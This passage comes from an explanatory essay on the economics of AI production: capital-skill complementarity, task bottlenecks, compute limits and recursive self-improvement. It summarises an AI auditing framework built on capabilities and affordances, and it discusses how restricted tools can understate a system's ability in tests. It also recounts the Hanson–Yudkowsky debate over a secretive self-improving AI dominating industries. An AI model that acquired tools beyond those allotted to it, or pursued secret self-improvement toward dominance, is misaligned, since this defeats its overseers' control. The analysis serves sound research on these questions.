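Krusell and colleagues estimated σ at 0.401 and ρ at −0.495, which give elasticities of substitution with equipment of 1.67 for unskilled labour and 0.67 for skilled labour. The elasticity for unskilled labour is above one, so firms that buy cheaper equipment can readily use it in place of unskilled workers. Equipment is a poor substitute for skilled workers, whose elasticity is below one, and firms that buy more of it want more skilled workers.

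If each worker's efficiency stays constant, the skill premium grows at roughly

(1 − σ)(g_U − g_S) + (σ − ρ) × λ(E/S)^ρ × (g_E − g_S)

where each g is a growth rate. The first term is the effect of supply. With σ at 0.401, the premium falls by about 0.6 percent for every percentage point by which skilled labour outgrows unskilled labour. The second term raises the premium whenever equipment grows faster than skilled labour, and equipment grew very fast. Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021), in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, put the stock in 2019 at more than eighty times its 1963 level, whereas the stock of buildings and other structures was less than five times as large. According to the published version of the original study, *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality* (2000), changes in the observed inputs alone account for most of the movement in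 the premium over thirty years. Dividing the inputs more finely had left much less for a residual to explain.

Two groups have since re-estimated the elasticities with longer records.

| Estimate | Period | Equipment and unskilled labour | Equipment and skilled labour | σ − ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell and colleagues | 1963–1992 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Maliar and colleagues | 1963–2017 | 1.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
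| Ohanian and colleagues | 1963–2019 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The two groups' new estimates are nearly identical, but their interpretations are opposite. Maliar and colleagues take the higher elasticities as a sign that capital-skill complementarity increasingly matters. Ohanian and colleagues conclude that equipment and skilled labour have become somewhat less complementary, perhaps because newer technology such as AI is replacing some skilled work. The second interpretation fits the formula better, since the gap between σ and ρ has narrowed. But the change may reflect the fall in labour's share of income more than it reflects technology. The original estimates implied that labour would receive about 78 percent of income by 2019, up from an average of 69 percent, and weaker complementarity lowers that forecast.

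The original estimates did better on wages. Given the actual inputs after 1992, they predicted the rise in the skill premium until the early 2000s and its slower growth over the following decade, and missed only a recent upturn. A single figure for workers and their equipment combined could not have produced that forecast, because it would not have shown that equipment was growing faster than skill.

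The national elasticities hide a lot of variation between industries. *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality* (Valdes-Bobes, 2025) estimated the same model for 53 American industries and found capital-skill complementarity in 44 of them, with σ ranging from −3.75 to 1. A national elasticity can also differ from any one firm's. Cheaper equipment helps the firms that use a lot of it to expand. If those firms also employ many skilled workers, demand for skill rises even if no firm changes how it works.

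### AI as a separate kind of capital

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, add AI to this production function as a kind of capital alongside structures and equipment. They built their own series for AI capital, which national accounts lack, from data on the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. They related the chips' prices to their speed, memory and power use, and estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024. Adjusted for quality, the stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, which was less than 5 percent of the stock of structures.

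One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and the composite of equipment and skilled labour is about 0.89. This makes them complements, but only just, and gives little support to the idea that AI was broadly replacing skilled workers. But AI's weight in production was only about 2.4 percent, too small to have much effect on national totals, and the series for the AI stock ends in 2024. The estimate is therefore a weak guide to the effects of much more capable systems.

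In their simulations, doubling AI's weight in production lowers output by about 1.9 percent, because the economy then depends more on an input it has little of. Halving the price of AI capital raises output by about 1 percent. When both changes happen together, output stays almost the same, rather than falling by the roughly 0.9 percent that the separate effects add up to, because cheaper AI capital lets the economy use more of the input it now depends on.

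The chips in this account are computing hardware, which the EU's Code of Practice lists as an affordance. A better model running on the same chips would raise output without adding to the stock of AI capital, so its contribution would be counted in the residual. Luduvice and Pinheiro separate AI from other equipment, but not a model's capability from its access.

### Computers, pencils and who gets the tools

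Economists have also tried to measure what a tool adds by comparing people who use it with people who don't. In 1993 Alan Krueger reported that American workers who used computers at work earned about 15 to 20 percent more than otherwise similar workers who did not. *Computers and the Wage Structure* reports that the share of workers using computers rose from 25 to 47 percent between 1984 and 1993. If computers had caused the difference in pay, their spread could explain much of the rise in inequality.

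*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) repeated the exercise with German surveys that also asked about other tools. German computer users earned a premium very similar to the American one. But workers who used pens or pencils also earned a large premium, as did those who used calculators or telephones, and those who worked sitting down.

Selection is a more likely explanation, since hardly anyone believes that handing a worker a pencil or a chair would raise their wages that much. People who use pencils at work mostly have desk jobs, and employers tend to fill those jobs with people who have other valuable qualities that the surveys do not record. If selection explains the pencil premium, it may explain much of the computer premium too. *Computers and the Wage Structure* reaches a similar conclusion because a computer premium this large would imply that the average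 user needed training worth two years of schooling to operate a computer at work.

Computers may still add to output, and Engelbart's brick test showed how much a good pencil adds. But pencils are cheap and any applicant can use one, so employers needn't pay extra for someone who can. A wage premium would therefore be a poor measure of a tool's marginal product even without selection.

In *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, Spitz-Oener (2007) wrote that research on computers and wages had effectively stopped after the pencil result, although most workers by then spent much of the day at a computer. With AI, it is also easy to mistake a model's ability for the effect of its tools. If a laboratory gives internet access only to its best models, comparing them with its other models will overstate the effect of internet access, because some of the difference comes from the models' ability.

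A better method is to observe the same workers before and after they receive a tool. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, does this with 5,172 customer-support agents. The agents received an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they were free to ignore. They received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. On average, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour with the assistant. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

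In this job, then, the assistant substituted for skill. Much of that skill had come from other workers, because the assistant had learned from records of past conversations, including those of the company's best performers. Ability and tools could still be counted separately, but some of what had been some workers' ability would now be counted as part of a tool for others.

### Which abilities a thinking tool replaces

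Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, report that less skilled people gained more from AI in coding, writing and customer support, but more skilled people gained more in a debating competition and in learning mathematics. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, explain such differences with a model that divides ability into implementation skill (carrying out a task), opportunity judgment (noticing what could be improved) and payoff judgment (knowing what to do with a result).

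Imagine a designer improving a product. In each round, she spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and if she spots none, the work ends. When she does spot one, she decides how much effort to put in and makes a net gain of M on average. In the simplest version of the model, the whole job is worth

V = γM/(1 − γ)

The job is worth M if γ is 0.5 and 4M if γ is 0.8. If design software raises M from 10 to 15, a designer with a γ of 0.5 gains 5, and a more observant designer with a γ of 0.8 gains 20. Opportunity judgment always complements the tool, because someone who sees more to improve uses the tool more often.

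Agrawal and colleagues define a cognitive tool as one that makes success more likely or less costly at any level of effort, while making extra effort less worthwhile. Workers who get such a tool therefore put in less effort but are still better off. Agrawal and colleagues assume, but do not show, that the tool substitutes for implementation skill. The customer-support results are consistent with that assumption.

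Better payoff judgment can make an AI system more or less valuable. A system that improves a doctor's diagnoses is worth little if the doctor doesn't know how to treat the disease, so knowing the treatments usually makes the system more valuable. But a doctor who relies on the system may take less care. If this makes the diagnoses worse overall, the system is worth less to a doctor with good payoff judgment than to one without it, who acts on fewer of the wrong diagnoses.

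For one convenient choice of functions, the value of the job becomes

V = Γ × (bs + θ/s)

where s is implementation skill, θ is the quality of the tool, Γ grows with opportunity judgment, and b depends on payoff judgment and on how much each improvement is worth. A worker with half the skill gets twice the benefit from the tool, because θ is divided by s. Γ multiplies everything, so workers with better opportunity judgment gain more. If workers differ widely in implementation skill and less so in opportunity judgment, a better tool first narrows the differences between them and later widens them again.

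In this special case, the worker succeeds exactly as often with the tool as without it, and the only benefit is that the work takes less effort. A manager who recorded only the results would think the tool did nothing.

There is little direct evidence that ability divides into implementation and judgment. Agrawal and colleagues cite a debating competition in which a researcher gave an AI tool to randomly chosen students. The tool helped weaker debaters make clearer arguments and helped stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Clarity could depend on implementation and the other skills on judgment, but the study did not set out to separate the two.

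If the division is right, no single elasticity describes how ability and tools combine, because the same tool replaces one ability and complements another. The same may be true of AI systems. A scaffold that keeps a model's notes in order may make up for poor memory but be most useful to a model that is already good at choosing what to try next.

Tools can also change ability over time. In the basic model of Aouad and colleagues, skill, effort and AI assistance are perfect substitutes, so output depends only on their sum. Workers supply just enough effort for the sum to reach the level they prefer, and every improvement in the AI lets them do less. If people also develop skill through effort, as the paper then assumes, better assistance can lower output in the long run because workers who try less learn less. The paper cites an experiment in which software developers learned a new programming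 library. Those with AI assistance showed no significant gain in productivity and scored 17 percent lower on a later test of their understanding, though those who kept asking questions or adapting the AI's suggestions still learned. Taking a tool away from someone who has used it for a year may therefore not reveal the ability they started with, or the ability they would have had without it.

### Capabilities and affordances in a causal chain

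Apollo Research applied the idea of separate inputs to AI safety in its 2023 auditing framework, which traces an AI system's effects on the world back through their causes. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its capabilities, its affordances and its propensities, meaning its tendency to do some of the things it can do rather than others. Capabilities depend on what the system learned in training, and affordances depend on decisions about its release, security and connections. A model training on a fixed collection of text may become much more capable while it can affect almost nothing. Connecting a finished model to the internet changes its access but not what it has learned.

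The framework uses three terms for capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do with any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain in its current situation. A chatbot in storage has the absolute capability to chat but no contextual capability to chat until someone loads it. For a system that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, the addition is a reachable capability because the system could find an online calculator.

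If the first definition counts any hypothetical affordance, then six-digit addition is also an absolute capability of every system that can use a calculator, and a powerful enough tool would give a weak system almost any capability. Absolute capability is therefore a useful measure of the system itself only where tools cannot make up for what the system lacks. Apollo Research calls absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal", meaning that either can change while the other stays the same. That can be true even when the two are hard to tell apart in a test.

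In the framework, scaffolds affect both a system's affordances, through the programs that pass outputs between models, and its capabilities, through the prompts that guide those models. For example, a model with no hacking skills may acquire some if its instructions include the manual for a hacking program. Apollo Research therefore assigns capabilities to the system, which includes the prompts and databases, rather than to the model alone. An operator who adds a browser and instructions for using it changes both the system's affordances and its capabilities.

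The framework recommends an audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances, whether by releasing it more widely, connecting new tools or loosening its restrictions. It also recommends releasing systems in stages, so that trusted researchers can estimate their absolute capabilities before the public gets access. This is a good practical reason to record capabilities and affordances separately. A score from a test with limited tools goes out of date when the operator adds more, even though the model is the same. Anyone who has recorded which tools the model had will know that the score no longer applies.

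According to the framework, testing capability separately can show that a system is able to do something, but a failed test does not prove that it is unable. The framework also predicts that capability and access will rise together in very capable systems, partly because thieves will want to steal those systems.

Later frameworks have mostly kept the distinction. Charlotte Stix, who helped write the 2023 framework, used it again in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, and the EU's Code of Practice uses it too. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* also has two categories but defines them differently. It treats letting a model run code as a change in capabilities, whereas the 2023 framework treats it as a change in affordances, for which the developer should expect an audit.

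## The view that the scarcest input sets the output

When inputs depend heavily on one another, a single poor one can spoil the result. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because its O-rings, a type of seal, malfunctioned in the cold. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents a production function for work in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product.

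Kremer describes each worker by a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A worker with a q of 0.95 might ruin one product in twenty, or take 5 percent off the value of every one. Expected output from n tasks is

Y = K^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where K is capital, α is capital's share of income, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital and no mistakes. The qualities multiply, so small losses build up over a long job. With ten tasks, the results are as follows.

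| Quality of the ten tasks | Share of full value that survives |
|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Nine perfect, one at 0.5 | 0.50 |

If an employer in the third row made the nine good workers perfect, the figure would rise only to the one in the fourth row. Raising the weak worker to 0.99 instead would bring it to 0.90.

Output depends on the quality of every task, not only the weakest. The product of two qualities is the square of the square-root rule in the first section, so the elasticity of substitution between them is one. Higher quality in one task can therefore make up for lower quality in another, but only up to a point, because no quality can exceed 1. Kremer also assumes that extra workers cannot make up for low quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

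### Why able workers get able colleagues and more capital

Suppose a job has two tasks, and two workers have a quality of 0.9 and two have 0.5. If firms pair workers of equal quality, the two products keep 0.81 and 0.25 of their value, or 1.06 in total. Mixed pairs keep 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. A firm that employs a 0.9 worker gains 0.36 by filling the other post with a 0.9 rather than a 0.5, while a firm with a 0.5 worker gains only 0.20. The first firm will therefore pay more for the second 0.9 worker, so able workers end up together.

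Careful workers also end up with more capital, because they waste less of the money spent on renting machines. If α is one third, a firm's capital, output and total wages are all 86 percent higher with ten workers of quality 0.99 than with ten of quality 0.95, although the better workers are only about 4 percent better at each task.

Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries earn more in investment banks than in retail banks, and why productivity differs so much between countries. In the early twentieth century, one New England cotton worker did as much work as 2.3 German workers or nearly six Japanese workers using the same equipment. Kremer accepts that each of these facts may have other causes. For example, banks might share profits with their secretaries or want to keep pay fairly equal within the firm.

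If the theory is right, employers' records will contain few cases in which one input is much better than another, which are the cases that distinguish between production functions. Surgeons who operate at more than one hospital provide some of these cases.

### Automating one task at a time

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) ask what happens when a machine takes over some of the tasks in a job like this. The worker has a fixed amount of time and can now spend more of it on the remaining tasks. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas works through a simple version in which the quality of a task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it.

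Suppose a job has ten equal tasks, and a machine takes over one of them and does it exactly as well as the worker did. The worker can now spend a ninth of the day on each remaining task instead of a tenth, and does each about 11 percent better. These gains multiply across the nine tasks, so output rises to 2.58 times its original level. If a second machine takes over another task, the worker does the remaining eight 25 percent better than at the start, and output rises to 5.96 times the original.

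The first machine therefore adds 1.58 and the second adds 3.38. If each machine costs as much as two units of the original output, a firm loses money by buying one but makes a profit by buying both. This is why Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to adopt automation in bundles, even when machines improve smoothly. The worker's income can also rise, because each task left to the worker now affects a more valuable product.

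The gains are so large here because extra time improves quality without limit. If quality were capped at 1 and the worker already did every task at 0.95, perfecting the other nine tasks would raise output by at most 59 percent, and a second machine might add little.

Imas gives another reason for sudden adoption. If a firm automates one of a job's 20 tasks, the firm still needs the worker for the other 19. If only one task remains, automating it saves the whole wage, so the firm will spend far more on automating that task. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job consists mainly of one task, than about management consultants.

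### Chains of steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the order in which people do the work. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. An AI system could do the middle three steps in a row, with the data scientist checking only the finished report. The paper calls such a run of steps a chain. A longer chain needs no more checking per attempt, but it is more likely to fail at some step.

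Suppose that checking a report takes 10 minutes, and that the AI gets both the analysis and the report right in 81 percent of attempts. The data scientist then spends about 12.3 minutes on checking, including repeats. Fetching the data by hand takes 5 minutes, and checking data that the AI had fetched would take 6, so nobody would give the AI that step alone. Adding the step to the AI's chain could still save time, because the data would not need a separate check and the only drawback would be more failed reports.

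| AI's success rate at fetching data | Human minutes if the AI fetches the data | Human minutes if the data scientist does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 24.7 | 17.3 |
| 71 percent | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| 90 percent | 13.7 | 17.3 |

Improvements in the AI's ability to fetch data don't help this data scientist until its success rate passes about 71 percent. After that, the data scientist hands the step to the AI, even though a person would do it better in isolation. Demirer and colleagues predict uneven gains like these, and the paper's NBER summary compares them to the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology brings little or no benefit at first and a lot later.

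To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined a database of occupational tasks with ratings of which tasks AI could help with and records of what people used Anthropic's AI for. They found that the steps AI does tend to be next to one another. Among occupations with the same share of steps AI could help with, AI did less of the work where those steps were scattered. Similar steps were also more likely to be done by AI in occupations where AI did the neighbouring ones.

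The last result is the most persuasive because it compares similar steps in different settings. But an occupation that keeps all its records on computers might use AI for many neighbouring steps even if this saved no checking. The order of the steps also came from a GPT model rather than from observing people at work.

Bottlenecks can also arise across a whole economy. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model AI that helps workers without replacing them, and find that productivity is especially sensitive to tasks that few workers do.

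### Marginal returns to intelligence

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed asking how much a little more intelligence adds, as economists do for labour or land. His example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He wanted to know which other inputs become scarce when intelligence is plentiful.

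*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists his five answers:

- experiments take time;
- some problems need data that nobody has yet;
- some systems are intrinsically complex;
- people may resist a change, or the work may require them;
- physical laws set hard limits.

Only some of these limits resemble a shortage of planes, which buying more planes would fix. A laboratory can buy more equipment, but it cannot change a physical law. A cleverer researcher might also need fewer experiments, so intelligence could partly make up for a shortage of them.

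In longer extracts on the website Brothers Judd, Amodei calls two views equally implausible, that more intelligence would achieve little and that it would work like magic. He expected the truth to lie between them and to vary by task and field. He also thought that AI would probably help to create more powerful AI, but that diminishing returns would make the effect smaller than people might imagine.

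### The ceiling on output

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put this idea into a production function. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people or machines can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs objects or someone's presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. Total output is

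Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where P is physical output, I is intelligence output and τ is the weight on the physical sector. This is the constant-elasticity formula from the first section. If the elasticity is below one and P stays fixed, output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P however large I becomes. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

The table holds P at 1. The third column shows Kording and Marinescu's main case. The second column uses the lowest value they consider for the elasticity between the sectors, and the last column uses an elasticity above 1. Both use equal weights for simplicity.

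| Intelligence (I) | Elasticity 0.5, equal weights | Elasticity 0.6, physical weight 0.2 | Elasticity 1.33, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 11.0 | 915 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 11.2 | None |

In the second column, the first three extra units of intelligence add more than the next 96. But the height of the ceiling depends heavily on the weights, and Kording and Marinescu chose the weight of 0.2 to illustrate a particular pattern in wages. They also had no direct estimate of the elasticity, so they used one for capital and labour in American manufacturing. The calculation illustrates how saturation works, but it can't be used to estimate how near the ceiling is.

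Their evidence is also indirect. Computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, and Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time. Saturation could explain both results, but so could slow change in how organizations work. The Danish result also comes from early chatbots, which are a poor guide to systems that can carry out long tasks alone.

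In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording compares the limit to baseball, where no amount of intelligence would let a player reach every ball, because arms can only move so fast. One reader objected that poor intelligence may limit robots more than poor hardware does. If so, better AI would increase P as well as I, and raise the ceiling.

### Whether substitution gets easier

The strict form of the view also holds only if people keep producing things in the same way. But when a resource becomes scarce, people look for methods that use less of it. In Demirer and colleagues' theory, a firm cannot make up for a missing step. Firms use AI differently, though, and when Demirer and colleagues add the firms together, the economy as a whole can substitute one input for another. Kording and Marinescu likewise allow that technology may turn physical work into virtual work over time.

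The ceiling on output can be very high even when the elasticity is below one. With equal weights and P at 1, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 2.8 at 0.6 and 512 at 0.9. A defender of the view can reply that output may still grow slowly when the ceiling is high. Even at 0.9, raising intelligence from 1 to 100 increases output only about 7.5 times. Redesigning work also takes time, so substitution may be hard in the months when someone has to decide whether a new AI system is safe.

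AI research is a more direct test, because laboratories combine researchers with computing power for experiments. More careful researchers might learn as much from fewer experiments, which would make the two inputs good substitutes. But if every promising idea eventually needs a trial that uses a lot of computing power, a shortage of computing power will limit output however many researchers, human or artificial, a laboratory has.

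Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory keeps its costs as low as possible, then

ln(computing power per worker) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing power)

where σ is the elasticity. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratories used far more of it per worker. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes.

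Whitfill and Wu then measured the input in large experiments instead of raw computing power. As models grow, an experiment close to the size of the best models needs more computing power, so a laboratory with ten times as much may be able to run no more of these experiments than before. With this measure, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the two inputs would be close to perfect complements.

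The same laboratories thus appear at opposite ends of the scale, depending on what counts as the tool. The data cover only 27 combinations of firm and year, too few to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

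Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive and suggest ways to get better evidence. Laboratories could give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If the inputs are strong complements, doubling only one should add little, while doubling both should add a lot.

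Cunningham and colleagues also show how a bottleneck could end a burst of progress. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no compute, the total falls by at most half. Efficiency then follows the second column of the table above, rising quickly at first but never more than doubling.

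Some of the evidence for bottlenecks may reflect what researchers chose to look for. Past improvements in AI methods have helped most at large scale, which suggests that new methods will achieve little without more computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers expected to have more computing power, so they had little reason to look for methods that work without it. They would have more reason to look for such methods if computing power were scarce.

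Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed computing power and human staff. In his model, the pace depends on the slower of two kinds of progress, in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and in efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks).

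Tadepalli makes Kremer's point about chefs with AI researchers. He finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore treats research tasks as complements, with a main estimate of 0.61 for the elasticity and a range from 0 to 0.83. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies what the human researchers could do alone by at most

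(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do nine tenths. The remaining tasks still limit output, but the limit rises very quickly as their number falls.

In Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of cases. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 percent, so the more likely bottleneck was the amount of AI labour that the available computing power could supply. Knowing the elasticity exactly would remove only about 2 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, partly because he considers only values below one. The model leaves out the computing power that laboratories need for experiments, so it does not settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

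### Testing an able system with poor tools

The two versions of this view have different implications for testing AI. Suppose a job has ten steps, and one depends on a search tool that works half the time. An able model does each of the other nine with a quality of 0.99, and a weaker model does each with a quality of 0.95.

| Rule | Search tool | Able model's score | Weaker model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
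| Qualities multiply | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Qualities multiply | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Lowest quality counts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest quality counts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If the qualities multiply, the more able model scores about 1.45 times as much as the weaker one with either tool. With the poor tool, both models score below what they could achieve, but the test still shows which is better. If only the lowest quality counts, both models score the same with the poor tool, so that test can't show the difference between them.

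Under either rule, the able model's low score does not prove that the model lacks ability, since a better search tool would roughly double the score. Trying a series of slightly better tools might not reveal that a large gain is possible, because Demirer and colleagues' theory implies that a system can gain almost nothing from several improvements and then a great deal from the next. A tester would learn more by recording which step failed and repeating the job with a much better tool for that step.

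The view supports restricting access only if the ceiling is low enough. In the first section's invented example, catastrophe became possible at an output of 1.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, a system with an ability of 4 and tools held at 1 produces 1.6, which is above that threshold. For every level of ability to be safe with those tools, the ceiling would have to be below 1.5, which with equal weights requires an elasticity below about 0.37. Nobody has measured that elasticity for AI systems. The calculation also assumes that the tools stay at 1 whatever the system does, which would be false if the system could find better ones itself.

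## The view that ability acquires the tools it needs

Able people usually get better tools than the ones they start with. The carpenter who cuts 100 boards a day can save up for a second saw, build a jig that makes every board the same length, or talk a neighbour into lending a van. These better tools result from the carpenter's ability, so it would be misleading to treat them as a separate input whose quantity someone else sets. On the strong version of this view, ability alone determines the eventual outcome, and a shortage of tools only delays it.

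No system stays for long in the rows of the first section's table where ability and tools are unequal. A system with an ability of 4 and tools of 1 raises its tools to 4, and its output is then 4 under all three rules. The elasticity of substitution affects only what happens before that, but it can still matter a great deal, because a system usually has to use its old tools to get its first new ones. If the smaller input sets the output, an able system with poor tools produces no more than a weak one, so it has no more to trade or build with.

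### When capital catches up

Growth theory contains a mild version of this view. Economists often write output per worker as

Y/L = A(K/L)^α

where Y is output, L is the number of workers and K is capital. A stands for everything else that raises output, as T did in Solow's equation, so it covers organization and technology as well as ability. The exponent α is about one third.

If A doubles overnight, output per worker doubles at once. Each machine now adds twice as much as before, so firms want more machines, and people with higher incomes save more to pay for them. In the standard model this continues until capital has grown in the same proportion as output. If both end up g times as large, then

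g = 2 × g^(1/3), which gives g = 2^(3/2) ≈ 2.83

The table breaks the adjustment into rounds. In each round, capital catches up with the output of the round before.

| Stage | Capital per worker | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 |
| A doubles | 1 | 2 |
| First round of new capital | 2 | 2.52 |
| Second round | 2.52 | 2.72 |
| Third round | 2.72 | 2.79 |
| Limit | 2.83 | 2.83 |

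Each gain is a third of the one before it on a logarithmic scale, because α is one third. Output would end up 8 times as large if α were two thirds and 1,024 times as large if α were 0.9, and it would grow without limit if α were 1.

Growth accounting would attribute a third of the logarithmic growth in this example to capital. A defender of the view would attribute all of it to A, since nobody would have bought the extra machines if A had stayed the same. Both accounts fit the same figures for output and capital, but they differ on what would have happened if the firms had been unable to buy more machines. Output would have stayed at 2, as the first row in which A has doubled shows.

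The process is also slow. If wear on machines, growth in the workforce and technical progress add up to 8 percent a year, the economy closes only about 5 percent of the remaining gap each year, so closing half the gap takes about 13 years.

### Why Engelbart's group did not pull ahead

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether a small group could make this process fast and keep the gains to itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) includes their posts. "Foom" means a very fast rise in an AI's capabilities.

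Hanson began with tools that people use to improve other tools. Sometimes these tools improve one another in a loop, and the whole set gets better quickly for a while. He thought such bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company called UberTool, which spends millions on a promising set of tools, keeps the improvements secret, and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

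The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose 1962 report proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking. Engelbart was among the first to see that computers could help people improve computers. He led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson pointed out that the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

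Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea, and doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. Most tools need a few large insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. If UberTool failed for that reason, Hanson asked, why should anyone expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to succeed with the same plan?

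Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but gave a different reason. He compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For tools, k is the size of the next improvement that each improvement makes possible. If a first improvement is worth 10 percent and k stays at 0.5, all the later rounds together add only another 10. With a k of 0.9 the total reaches about 100 percent, and with a k of 1 or more it never stops growing. (The exponent α does the same job in the growth formula.)

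Yudkowsky thought k was far below 1 for Engelbart, partly because much of the work of thinking happens out of sight. Suppose Engelbart believed that better editing would make a writer 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into using the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2 percent. A computer helps people rearrange sentences, but coming up with good ones still depends on parts of the brain that the computer doesn't improve. Engelbart had also designed for users as able as himself, and his tools couldn't make other people that able. Yudkowsky's example of ordinary software development was the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, which 43 people had a say in for more than a year, with unimpressive results.

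Engelbart also depended on the rest of the world for most of his progress. He bought his chips and electricity from companies that his software did little to improve. If a group makes 1 percent of the advances it uses and becomes 50 percent better at making them, its overall progress speeds up by half a percent.

Hanson objected, asking whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than the tools of 1950, even at designing better computer tools. He also saw no reason to reserve the word "recursive" for changes to the mind itself, since many innovations make it easier to change other things. Yudkowsky replied that ordinary productivity was irrelevant. A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a machine, may run 50 percent faster after someone uses it to compile itself, but this speedup happens only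 once, because the faster version makes no better improvements than the slower one.

Both accounts explain why Engelbart's group fell short, so its failure can't show which is right. They disagree about what would happen with a tool that could do the toolmakers' own work. Yudkowsky said the outcome would be different if UberTool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the thinking that outsiders had done. Hanson's thousands of small insights would then come from the AI. Engelbart never had such a tool, and no one else had one in 2008.

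They also disagreed about how easily a leader's advantage spreads. Hanson listed conditions that help one competitor get far ahead, such as quality that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that hold it back, such as leaks, shared standards and a need for other firms' products. He thought the leaders in farming and industry had gained a smaller advantage than the first living things because information had become harder to keep secret. Yudkowsky accepted the list but wanted to add how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

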